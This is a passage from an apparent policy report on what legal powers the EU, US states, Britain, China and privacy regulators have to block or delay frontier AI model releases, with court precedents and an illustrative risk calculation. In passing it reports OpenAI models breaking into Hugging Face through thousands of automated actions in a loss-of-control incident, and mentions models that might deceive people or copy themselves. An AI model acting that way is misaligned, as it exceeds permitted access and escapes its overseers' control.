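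Article 2(8) contains an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing that a provider does outside a laboratory to gather data. That definition fits a planned trial better than an agent accidentally reaching the internet, even though the agent is then operating in the real world.

The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know that a model will reach the size threshold, which can happen before training is finished. Both rules would be odd if providers had no duties until they released the model. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

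However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The two sets of provisions are hard to reconcile, but the Act could be read as exempting experiments while covering a model that its developer has decided to sell. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were already asking in September whether the EU should update the law.

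The Commission assumes that it can act before launch, since its procedural rules allow an interim order to keep a model off the market. However, the Commission wrote those rules itself, so they are weak evidence of what Parliament and the member states meant.

The exemption matters less once the provider has released the model. From then on, the provider is required to have tested it properly, so the Commission can demand records of the pre-release tests and treat serious gaps as a breach. Waiting for the launch might delay officials by only a few days if the provider hosts the model, but it would be too late if the provider publishes the weights.

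### Challenging a decision in court

A provider in the EU has a clearer route to court than Anthropic had in Washington. The EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The provider would normally start in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and would have about two months to file.

The Commission might first argue that a "request" under Article 93 is not a decision, so there is nothing for a court to review. This would probably fail, because EU courts look at whether a measure has binding legal effects, and a request that exposes a company to a fine of up to 3% of its turnover surely does.

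The provider could then argue that the Commission got the facts wrong, denied the provider a hearing or chose a harsher measure than necessary. Judges check whether the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion, but they are reluctant to replace an expert authority's technical judgement with their own. The precautionary principle would also help the Commission, because it allows EU authorities to act before they are certain of a risk.

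An interim order would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. The Commission based its 2026 rules on two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither mentions taking a model off the market in the meantime. Under the EU treaties, the Commission may use such rules to carry out a law but not to give itself important new powers. When Parliament and the member states wanted the Commission to have interim powers over large online platforms, they wrote them into the Digital Services Act.

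The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models, so the rules only set out how to do so in an emergency. It could also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could take interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation did not mention them. That precedent gives the argument some support, but a judge might give it less weight because the EU has written such powers into its laws ever since. If the Commission lost, it could still use Article 93 with the exception for urgent measures.

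Suing the Commission does not suspend its decision. A provider that wanted its model back on sale quickly would have to ask the court's president for a temporary suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. EU judges rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable, because a company can claim compensation later. A start-up with one product might persuade them that it would go out of business before the court ruled, but OpenAI or Google could not.

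The court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel a fine or replace the Commission's figure with a lower or higher one. A provider that appeals could therefore end up paying more.

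## Which other authorities can stop a release?

China's internet regulator can keep a generative AI service from the public until the regulator is satisfied with it, without proving that the service is dangerous. European data-protection regulators can stop a model within days, but only over its use of personal data. American states can fine developers but have no express power to hold back a model. Britain's AISI can neither fine developers nor hold back a model.

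| Authority | Can it stop a model before release? | Can it act on doubt alone? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Not under its AI safety law | No, the developer must have broken a duty or its own published rules |
| New York, from January 2027 | Only by penalising a developer that has not filed basic company details | No |
| AISI (Britain) | No, though it can test a model if the developer agrees | No |
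| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, if the service is for the Chinese public | Yes |
| EU data-protection regulators | Yes, if the developer uses personal data | Yes, if the doubt is about privacy |

### California can fine a developer for breaking its own rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of a few listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The listed ways include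 giving expert help with a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, though it may redact trade secrets and some security details. The summary can come out at the same time as the model, so nobody in government has to read it before the release. The law lets each developer set its own thresholds for how much risk is too much. The Attorney General can sue if a developer breaks its own framework, misleads the public or fails to file a required report.

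The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in this group, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so it would rarely change a decision to launch. A developer can also change a promise in its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The first complaints came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, after the models in question had already been released. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group complained in September about the Astra models, saying OpenAI had not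 published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one for loss of control. The September complaint should be easier to prove, because a court can check whether a document exists without interpreting an ambiguous promise.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the broadcaster KQED. SB 53 did not cover the incident, because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now calls the gap a mistake.

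### The stronger bill that California rejected

Wiener had proposed a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties, and it would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. The bill's largest penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but an injunction did not, so a judge could have blocked a model before it hurt anyone if the Attorney General had shown that the risk was unreasonable.

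Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger. He then convened a working group to design a different policy (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The group proposed that developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and that officials check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a way out of the evidence dilemma. It is a sensible way to learn about the risks, but SB 53 gives California no way to block the release of a new model, even if the evidence shows that the model is dangerous.

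California's Attorney General might be able to stop a release under the state's older laws. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge stop a business that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, and SB 53 states that it does not limit remedies under existing law. The Attorney General could therefore ask a judge to block a release on the grounds that it would be unlawful to release a model in breach of the developer's own framework. The developer would answer that California had considered injunctions for AI models and decided against them. Nobody has tested the argument. Even if it succeeded, the Attorney General would need to identify a breach of the framework, and general doubts about the model's safety would not be enough.

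In mid-November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in state court, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit followed incidents, so the state was not acting on doubt alone. But it also covers the testing stage, which the European Commission is unsure it can regulate.

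### New York removed its ban before most developers had to think about it

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour.

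Hochul had signed the Act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, mostly copies California's duties, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original Act. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

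New York still places one condition on release. Before a large developer builds, releases or runs a frontier model there, it must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details. Unlike a licensing rule, this requirement does not let the regulator reject a model because its tests look weak. A developer that refused to file for a year would face a penalty of $365,000 plus the fees it owed.

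The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which Maria Vullo ran during the NRA dispute. It can write rules to implement the Act and may ask for more reporting or publication. But it would struggle to use those powers to restore a ban that lawmakers had just deleted.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit could catch a developer that habitually skips tests, but the auditor has no part in launches that happen between audits. Like the other state laws, the Illinois law relies on financial penalties.

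### Congress has not overridden the state laws

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and PBS reported that only one senator voted to keep it. Supporters then tried to add a similar provision to a defence bill, but this appeared to have failed by early December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

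The administration cannot cancel a state law with an executive order or a memo. It needs Congress or a judge to do that, so it turned to the courts. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of 9 January, set up a team to challenge state AI laws. The department also moved to join xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, though that law has little to do with frontier safety.

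Two proposals in Congress would affect the frontier laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state laws on model development for three years and make the approach of California, New York and Illinois federal law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators were working on a broader version in September. It would also override state AI laws, but would let the federal government block a model, a power no state has, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress has passed neither, so California's law remains in force and New York's is due to begin in January.

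### Britain can test a model only if the developer agrees

Britain's AISI, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government AI body in the world, has no legal right to see a model. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release since it was founded in 2023. It can tell a developer that a safeguard is weak, and companies have often fixed such problems, but it cannot delay the launch if the developer disagrees.

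In September 2026 AISI lost access without any dispute about its work. Politico reported, and a British official confirmed to Bloomberg, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first and had this policy "because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model.

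On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models, and that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted one.

AISI could presumably still study the public models after launch, as any customer can, but it would have lost the weeks in which a developer can fix a weakness before attackers can find it. The lack of access to Mythos 5.1 was more serious, because Anthropic offered that model only to a set of American organisations. British officials therefore could not independently assess a model that might find flaws in the software of British hospitals or banks.

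The American reason makes some sense for foreign customers, since each new user increases the chance that a model's findings will leak. It is less convincing for AISI, which had tested earlier American models before release and had helped attack Fable's safeguards in June. By excluding AISI, Washington also lost a second opinion.

A statute could give AISI the right to demand access. The Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and the government repeated the aim in that year's King's Speech but has not introduced a bill. If it did, American developers might face one government that required access and another that asked them to withhold it. Britain could bar a developer that refused access from the British market, but could not stop it from launching elsewhere.

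In Britain, the media regulator, Ofcom, can use the Online Safety Act to ask a court to order internet providers to block an online service. This power applies to services that fail in their duties over illegal content or the protection of children, so it would not help an official who thought a model's biology tests were inadequate.

### China requires approval, mainly of what a model says

China has the only large working pre-approval system for generative AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a provider to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot.

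The provider first tests its own model, then submits the results, information about its training data and its lists of forbidden keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Provincial officials also test the model by asking it questions. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the national office, which makes the final decision. The Cyberspace Administration had approved 346 services by the end of March 2025.

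A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in November 2025, lists 31 risks the provider must test for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and put a random sample of at least 1,000 to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

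These thresholds are unusually precise; no American or European law sets a pass mark for a frontier model. China can set one because its officials have firm views about which answers to political questions are wrong, and a reviewer can check each answer in a minute. A similar test for whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen would be much harder to write, since the answer may depend on weeks of laboratory work.

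The provider has the burden of proof, so an official who doubts the results can ask for changes or withhold approval without showing that the model would hurt anyone. Even with a numerical standard, the decision is not fully predictable. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on its second attempt, after months.

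The Cyberspace Administration publishes approvals but not rejections, so refusals are difficult to count, but delays are easier to see. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of companies got approval, partly because the rules were not yet in place. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the trade dispute with the United States had led the Cyberspace Administration to hold up AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba. If so, officials used a safety review as leverage on trade, which is the kind of abuse that Conner fears from Washington's secret framework.

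The system does little to address catastrophic risk. Questions about making a bomb can come up under terrorism, and the 2024 version of the standard advised providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these dangers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons at greater length, but it is guidance, so a provider can't fail it. A model that refuses every question about Tiananmen Square could meet the published thresholds even if it could easily hack into banks.

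The Interim Measures also apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public. A company that builds a Chinese chatbot on downloaded weights needs approval or registration for the chatbot. As the rules are written, a developer that posts its weights for download on a foreign website is not offering such a service. China's pre-approval therefore does least to control the release of weights, which nobody can reverse.

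### Privacy regulators have stopped models in days

Italy took ChatGPT offline more than three years before the US government forced out Fable. On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Its president signed the order alone as an emergency measure. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy within about a day.

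The Garante relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data. It objected that OpenAI appeared to have no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models, did not tell them it was doing so, produced false statements about them and did not check users' ages. It did not claim that ChatGPT posed the kind of danger that worried officials in Washington.

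The GDPR helps a regulator that has doubts but no proof, because companies must be able to show that they comply. OpenAI had to show a legal basis for its training data, and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, did not have to prove that there was none or that any Italian had been harmed. The burden of proof is also on the developer in China, but Italian officials had to use a published law, and a court could review their actions.

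ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added a privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. Users had been able to get around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, and that more people used tools that disguise their location.

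In December 2024 the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million for the same kinds of breach, but the Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The emergency order had ended long before the annulment. It achieved its purpose because OpenAI complied with it, whereas Anthropic later fought the order it faced in Washington.

Italy acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked what data the company collected, where it kept them and whether it had used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and banned the company from processing Italians' data on 30 January. No court is known to have ruled on that order.

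The DeepSeek order is a useful precedent for an agency that cannot see a developer's records, because DeepSeek's refusal to answer questions was enough for a block. But the order had limited practical effect. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, and people who had installed it could reportedly keep using it. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so Italians could still lawfully run the model themselves without sending any data to China.

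Privacy regulators can also intervene before a launch. In June 2023 Google postponed the European release of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not received the company's assessment of the privacy risks. Google released Bard there a month later with extra privacy controls. Britain has similar rules, and in October 2023 its Information Commissioner threatened to stop Snap from offering its My AI chatbot because Snap appeared not to have properly assessed the risks to children before releasing it. Snap produced a better assessment and kept the chatbot. In both cases the regulator objected to a missing or inadequate risk assessment rather than to proven harm, and the company then did the required work.

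An AI safety regulator would want to do something close to that about inadequate testing, but the preparatory work at issue here concerned privacy. A developer with carefully chosen training data and an excellent privacy notice could release a model that writes code for devastating cyberattacks, and a data-protection authority would have few grounds to object. If the authority used a minor privacy fault as an excuse to block a model it considered dangerous, the developer could argue in court that the block was disproportionate or that the authority had misused its powers.

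Italy would also find it harder to repeat the ChatGPT order. In 2023 OpenAI had no main office in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. It has since made its Irish company responsible for Europeans' data, which puts Ireland's regulator in charge of most cases. The Garante could still act in urgent cases, but its order would normally last no more than three months and apply only in Italy.

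## How much evidence does the law require when the harm has not happened?

American and European courts have often let agencies act against harms that had not happened and might never happen. The wording of the statute mainly determines how likely the harm must be, and it also determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The leading cases concern products such as leaded petrol, animal feed and vaping liquid, not AI, but a judge reviewing an ordinary regulator's decision to block a model would start from them.

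### Danger without proof of harm

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines more efficient, and by the 1970s about 90% of the country's petrol contained it. Nobody seriously disputed that lead is toxic in high concentrations, or that car exhausts produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, it makes no difference where it came from, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had great difficulty isolating the harm caused by lead from cars.

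The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages over five years. Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. They won before a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but lost 5–4 before the full court in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

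The majority reasoned that danger does not require actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. The harm did not have to be probable either. The judges treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so an agency may act on a small chance of a great harm or a larger chance of a lesser one. It may rely on incomplete data, trends and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

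The companies also wanted the EPA to consider lead from petrol in isolation. The D.C. Circuit let the agency count the lead people were already getting from other sources, and compared the companies' approach to asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does. This partly answers a developer who says that its model adds little risk, but the EPA could remove most of the lead from the air by regulating petrol, whereas blocking one of several equally capable models might not make anyone safer.

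The EPA also helped its case by choosing a gradual reduction. The judges cited an earlier case in which a company was dumping mining waste in Lake Superior, and doctors had an unproved theory that the waste caused cancer. Another appeals court found that the theory was enough to count as danger, but gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was somewhat remote. By the same logic, an agency with weak evidence would find it easier to defend a short delay to a model's release than a ban.

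By contrast, the D.C. Circuit read another section of the same Act, which covered pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, as requiring actual harm. Congress had a reason to be stricter there, since listing a pollutant under that section required the EPA to set national air standards and every state to plan how to meet them. An AI statute could likewise require stronger evidence for a more disruptive power.

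### A significant risk, and who must show it

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lost a similar argument four years later. Benzene, a common industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, so in 1978 it cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest level it thought employers could achieve. It estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment, and its figures implied that about 35,000 workers would be exposed to less benzene. An industry witness calculated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected this estimate but did not produce its own.

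In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new, stricter limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that the old limit exposed workers to a significant risk. Only two other justices joined that passage, but lower courts have generally followed it.

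The "more likely than not" standard applies to the existence of the risk, not to the harm, so it is less strict than it first sounds when compared with the Ethyl decision. If a building inspector has good evidence that a staircase has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing this year, the inspector is probably right about the risk even though the staircase will probably stay up. Stevens did not set a figure for a significant risk. He thought that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant.

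He also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them, and to err towards too much protection. But the agency still had to estimate the risk, and could not instead require industry to prove that benzene was safe. The side proposing a rule normally has the burden of proof, and Congress had changed that for some other toxic substances but not for OSHA. An AI regulator that blocked every model whose developer could not prove it safe would repeat OSHA's mistake, unless its statute put the burden on the developer.

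### What judges leave to the agency

Judges are most reluctant to second-guess an agency when the science is unsettled. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards for power plants to assume that buried radioactive waste would never leak, though it admitted that this was uncertain. Environmentalists challenged the assumption, but the Supreme Court upheld it 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

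The Commission helped its case by disclosing its doubts and by offsetting the optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. The case also shows that deference can favour the less cautious choice. The Commission's uncertain prediction made it easier to build power plants, so an AI agency that cleared a model on incomplete evidence could expect much the same treatment from the courts as one that blocked it.

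Later that month the Supreme Court ruled against an agency that had used uncertainty to justify dropping a safety rule. The federal highway safety agency had told carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. It cancelled the requirement in 1981, after learning that manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, so the agency said it could no longer predict that people would use them. The insurer State Farm sued.

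The justices accepted that an agency may act on serious doubts, but it must explain how the evidence led to its decision, and usually why it did not look for more evidence first. The highway agency had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. An AI regulator would similarly need to explain why a better filter or a smaller release would not solve the problem. Its lawyers could not supply the missing reasons later, because judges assess the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

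In the Ethyl case, the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", and from 1984 federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though a well-reasoned agency view can still influence them. They still defer to an agency's findings of fact if evidence supports them.

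Suppose Congress let an agency block a "dangerous" model. A judge would now decide whether a model can be dangerous merely because nobody has tested it properly, and if the judge said no, the agency's expertise would not help. The judge would still be slow to reject an agency's conclusion, based on its own tests, that the model could break into a bank. Congress can give an agency more discretion by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The statute's wording therefore matters more than it did in 1976, and officials who want to act on doubts about testing need a statute that mentions testing.

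### Europe's precautionary principle

In EU law, the precautionary principle covers these situations. The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. European governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that related human medicines would stop working. The Council, which represents the member states, banned virginiamycin in feed in 1998, and its manufacturer, Pfizer, sued.

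Pfizer first asked a judge to suspend the ban temporarily. He refused because he could not rule out the risk and the consequences would be very serious, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Pfizer then lost the main case, the court announced in a September 2002 press release.

*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case, quotes the judges' ruling that the authorities did not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real, but could not adopt "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on conjecture that nobody had scientifically verified. The judges also allowed the Council to depart from the advice of its own scientific committee because it had given scientific reasons for doing so.

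An EU official could probably satisfy this test with an evaluation in which a model wrote working attack code, even if the model's safeguards might stop real users from getting the same result. Arguing that any very large model might do something terrible would not be enough. A thin safety report would probably not be enough either, unless other evidence showed that the danger was more than hypothetical.

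Critics of the precautionary principle point out that precautions have risks too. Banning virginiamycin made animals grow more slowly, which was mostly an economic loss. Blocking a model that finds software flaws may leave a hospital with an unfixed flaw that an attacker later finds by other means. The principle allows officials to act under uncertainty, but it gives them no way to judge which of two uncertain harms is worse.

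### When the developer has to make the case

An agency's position is much stronger if the law requires its approval before release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new drug if the manufacturer has not run adequate tests, by all reasonably applicable methods, to show whether it is safe, or if the results do not show that it is safe. The FDA therefore does not need to determine whether a drug is dangerous or just badly tested before refusing it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses a similar system for AI, in which a developer would have to demonstrate safety through testing, threat modelling and analysis before getting permission to release a model.

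The Supreme Court recently considered how far an agency can go in requiring companies to justify their products. Under a 2009 law, a company may sell a new tobacco product only if it shows that doing so would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health" (question presented in the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, 2024). The FDA must refuse if there is "a lack of a showing" that the product meets this standard (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*, 2025). By the September 2020 deadline, the agency had received applications for more than 6 million vaping products, many of them already on sale. By January 2025 it had authorised 34, none of them in a sweet flavour.

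Two companies had applied to sell e-cigarette liquids with names such as "Iced Pineapple Express". They needed to show that sweet flavours helped adult smokers give up cigarettes better than tobacco-flavoured products did, and by enough to outweigh their appeal to teenagers. The FDA found their evidence too weak and rejected their applications.

The companies complained that the agency had changed its evidence requirements partway through the process. The agency had said in its guidance that it did not expect long-term studies. In July 2021, an internal memo advised staff that an application without a randomised trial or a study following users over time would probably fail. A replacement memo a month later allowed other kinds of strong evidence. A federal appeals court agreed with the companies, but the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 in April 2025 that the lower court had been wrong to set aside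 the refusals, according to SCOTUSblog. The justices found the FDA's decisions consistent enough with its guidance. The agency did not have to specify in advance exactly which studies would suffice, and could develop its standard as it decided individual applications.

This ruling was generous to an agency that doubts an applicant's evidence. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, takes it as a reminder that agencies still receive deference after *Loper Bright*. Under a similar AI law, a developer could be denied approval for not running a test that nobody had told it to run. But the FDA had some evidence of harm, from surveys showing that sweet flavours attracted young people. The justices also did not excuse the agency for refusing to read the companies' marketing plans, which described how they would keep the products from children. They told the appeals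 court to reconsider whether that mistake had affected the outcome.

The burden changes if the FDA wants to recall a tobacco product for a defect. Under the same law, it must find a "reasonable probability" that the product has an unusual defect that would cause serious injury or death. If the evidence were inconclusive, the agency would have to refuse a new product but could not recall one already on sale. The European Commission's power over AI models is closer to the recall power, since the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can demand safeguards. US export officials need only find an "unacceptable risk" to require a company to apply for a licence.

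### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that delaying a model for a month would cost $0.5 billion, including the benefits its users would lose. If the model is dangerous, releasing it today would cause $10 billion of harm. The delay would prevent all that harm, because the developer would use the month to repair the safeguards.

Delay costs $0.5 billion whether the model is safe or dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in harm, so blocking the release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 5%. If officials start with an estimate of 2%, perhaps from experience with earlier models, the expected harm is $0.2 billion. That is less than the cost of delay, so they should allow the release.

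Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 20 would be dangerous and 980 safe. The test would flag 16 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 16 in 114 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%. It would pass 4 dangerous models and 882 safe ones, so a model that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous.

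If the test flags the model, the agency should block it, because the delay costs $0.5 billion and averts an expected $1.4 billion of harm. But six out of seven flagged models are safe, so an agency that followed this rule would delay 98 safe models to catch 16 dangerous ones. The developers of those 98 could truthfully say that nobody had proved harm.

The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions:

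| What changes | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance needed to justify a month's delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 5% | Block |
| The delay averts half the harm | 14% | 10% | Block |
| The delay averts a quarter of the harm | 14% | 20% | Release |
| The test flags 50% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones | 3% | 5% | Release |
| Officials start from 0.5% instead of 2% | 4% | 5% | Release |

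A month's delay may avert only part of the harm, because the developer may not be able to fully repair the safeguards in that time or attackers may use a rival's model instead. In this example, a delay after a flag is worthwhile only if it averts at least 36% of the harm.

A flag from the poor test raises the estimate only to about 3%, so officials should allow the release whatever the result. Now suppose a developer reports that its model passed a good test, which lowers the estimate to 0.5%. If officials then discover that the test was worthless, the estimate returns to 2%, not 14%. The discovery removes a reason for confidence, but it is not evidence of danger unless the developer seems to have chosen the bad test to hide something.

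Officials may still have good reason to wait for a proper test. Without one, they would release the model and expect $200 million of harm. A test would cut the expected loss to about $97 million: $57 million from delaying the models it flags and $40 million from the dangerous ones it misses. The saving of about $103 million equals the cost of roughly six days' delay, so on these figures doubt about the testing justifies holding the model for up to that long to test it properly, but not blocking it for a month.

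Under the Ethyl decision, a 14% chance of a $10 billion harm would easily count as danger. It is also far above the one-in-a-thousand risk that Justice Stevens thought a reasonable person might find significant. To defend a block in court, the agency would have to show that the chance was about 14%. This would be difficult because it would need evidence for both the 2% starting estimate and the test's error rates, which it used to calculate that figure.

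### Are medicines a fair comparison?

A drug company can usually provide such evidence. Before a trial begins, it agrees with the regulator on an endpoint, such as how many patients are alive after five years. It then gives the drug to one group and a placebo or an existing treatment to another, and compares the results. People may disagree about whether the benefit is worth the side effects, but they can all refer to the same numbers.

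Nobody has agreed on what outcome to measure when testing a model for rare, catastrophic misuse, and a developer cannot run a controlled trial that gives the model to some criminals and withholds it from others. Even drug trials are poor at finding rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. A red team that makes 3,000 unsuccessful attempts on a model has even less assurance, because side effects occur by chance, while attackers deliberately search for a request that works.

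A statute could require the developer to show something measurable, such as that the model cannot complete a certain kind of attack without human help. Medicine regulators also accept substitute measures. They approve drugs that lower blood pressure, for example, without waiting for proof that the drugs prevent strokes. Such measures are sometimes badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths, until a trial found that some of the drugs caused more deaths than a placebo.

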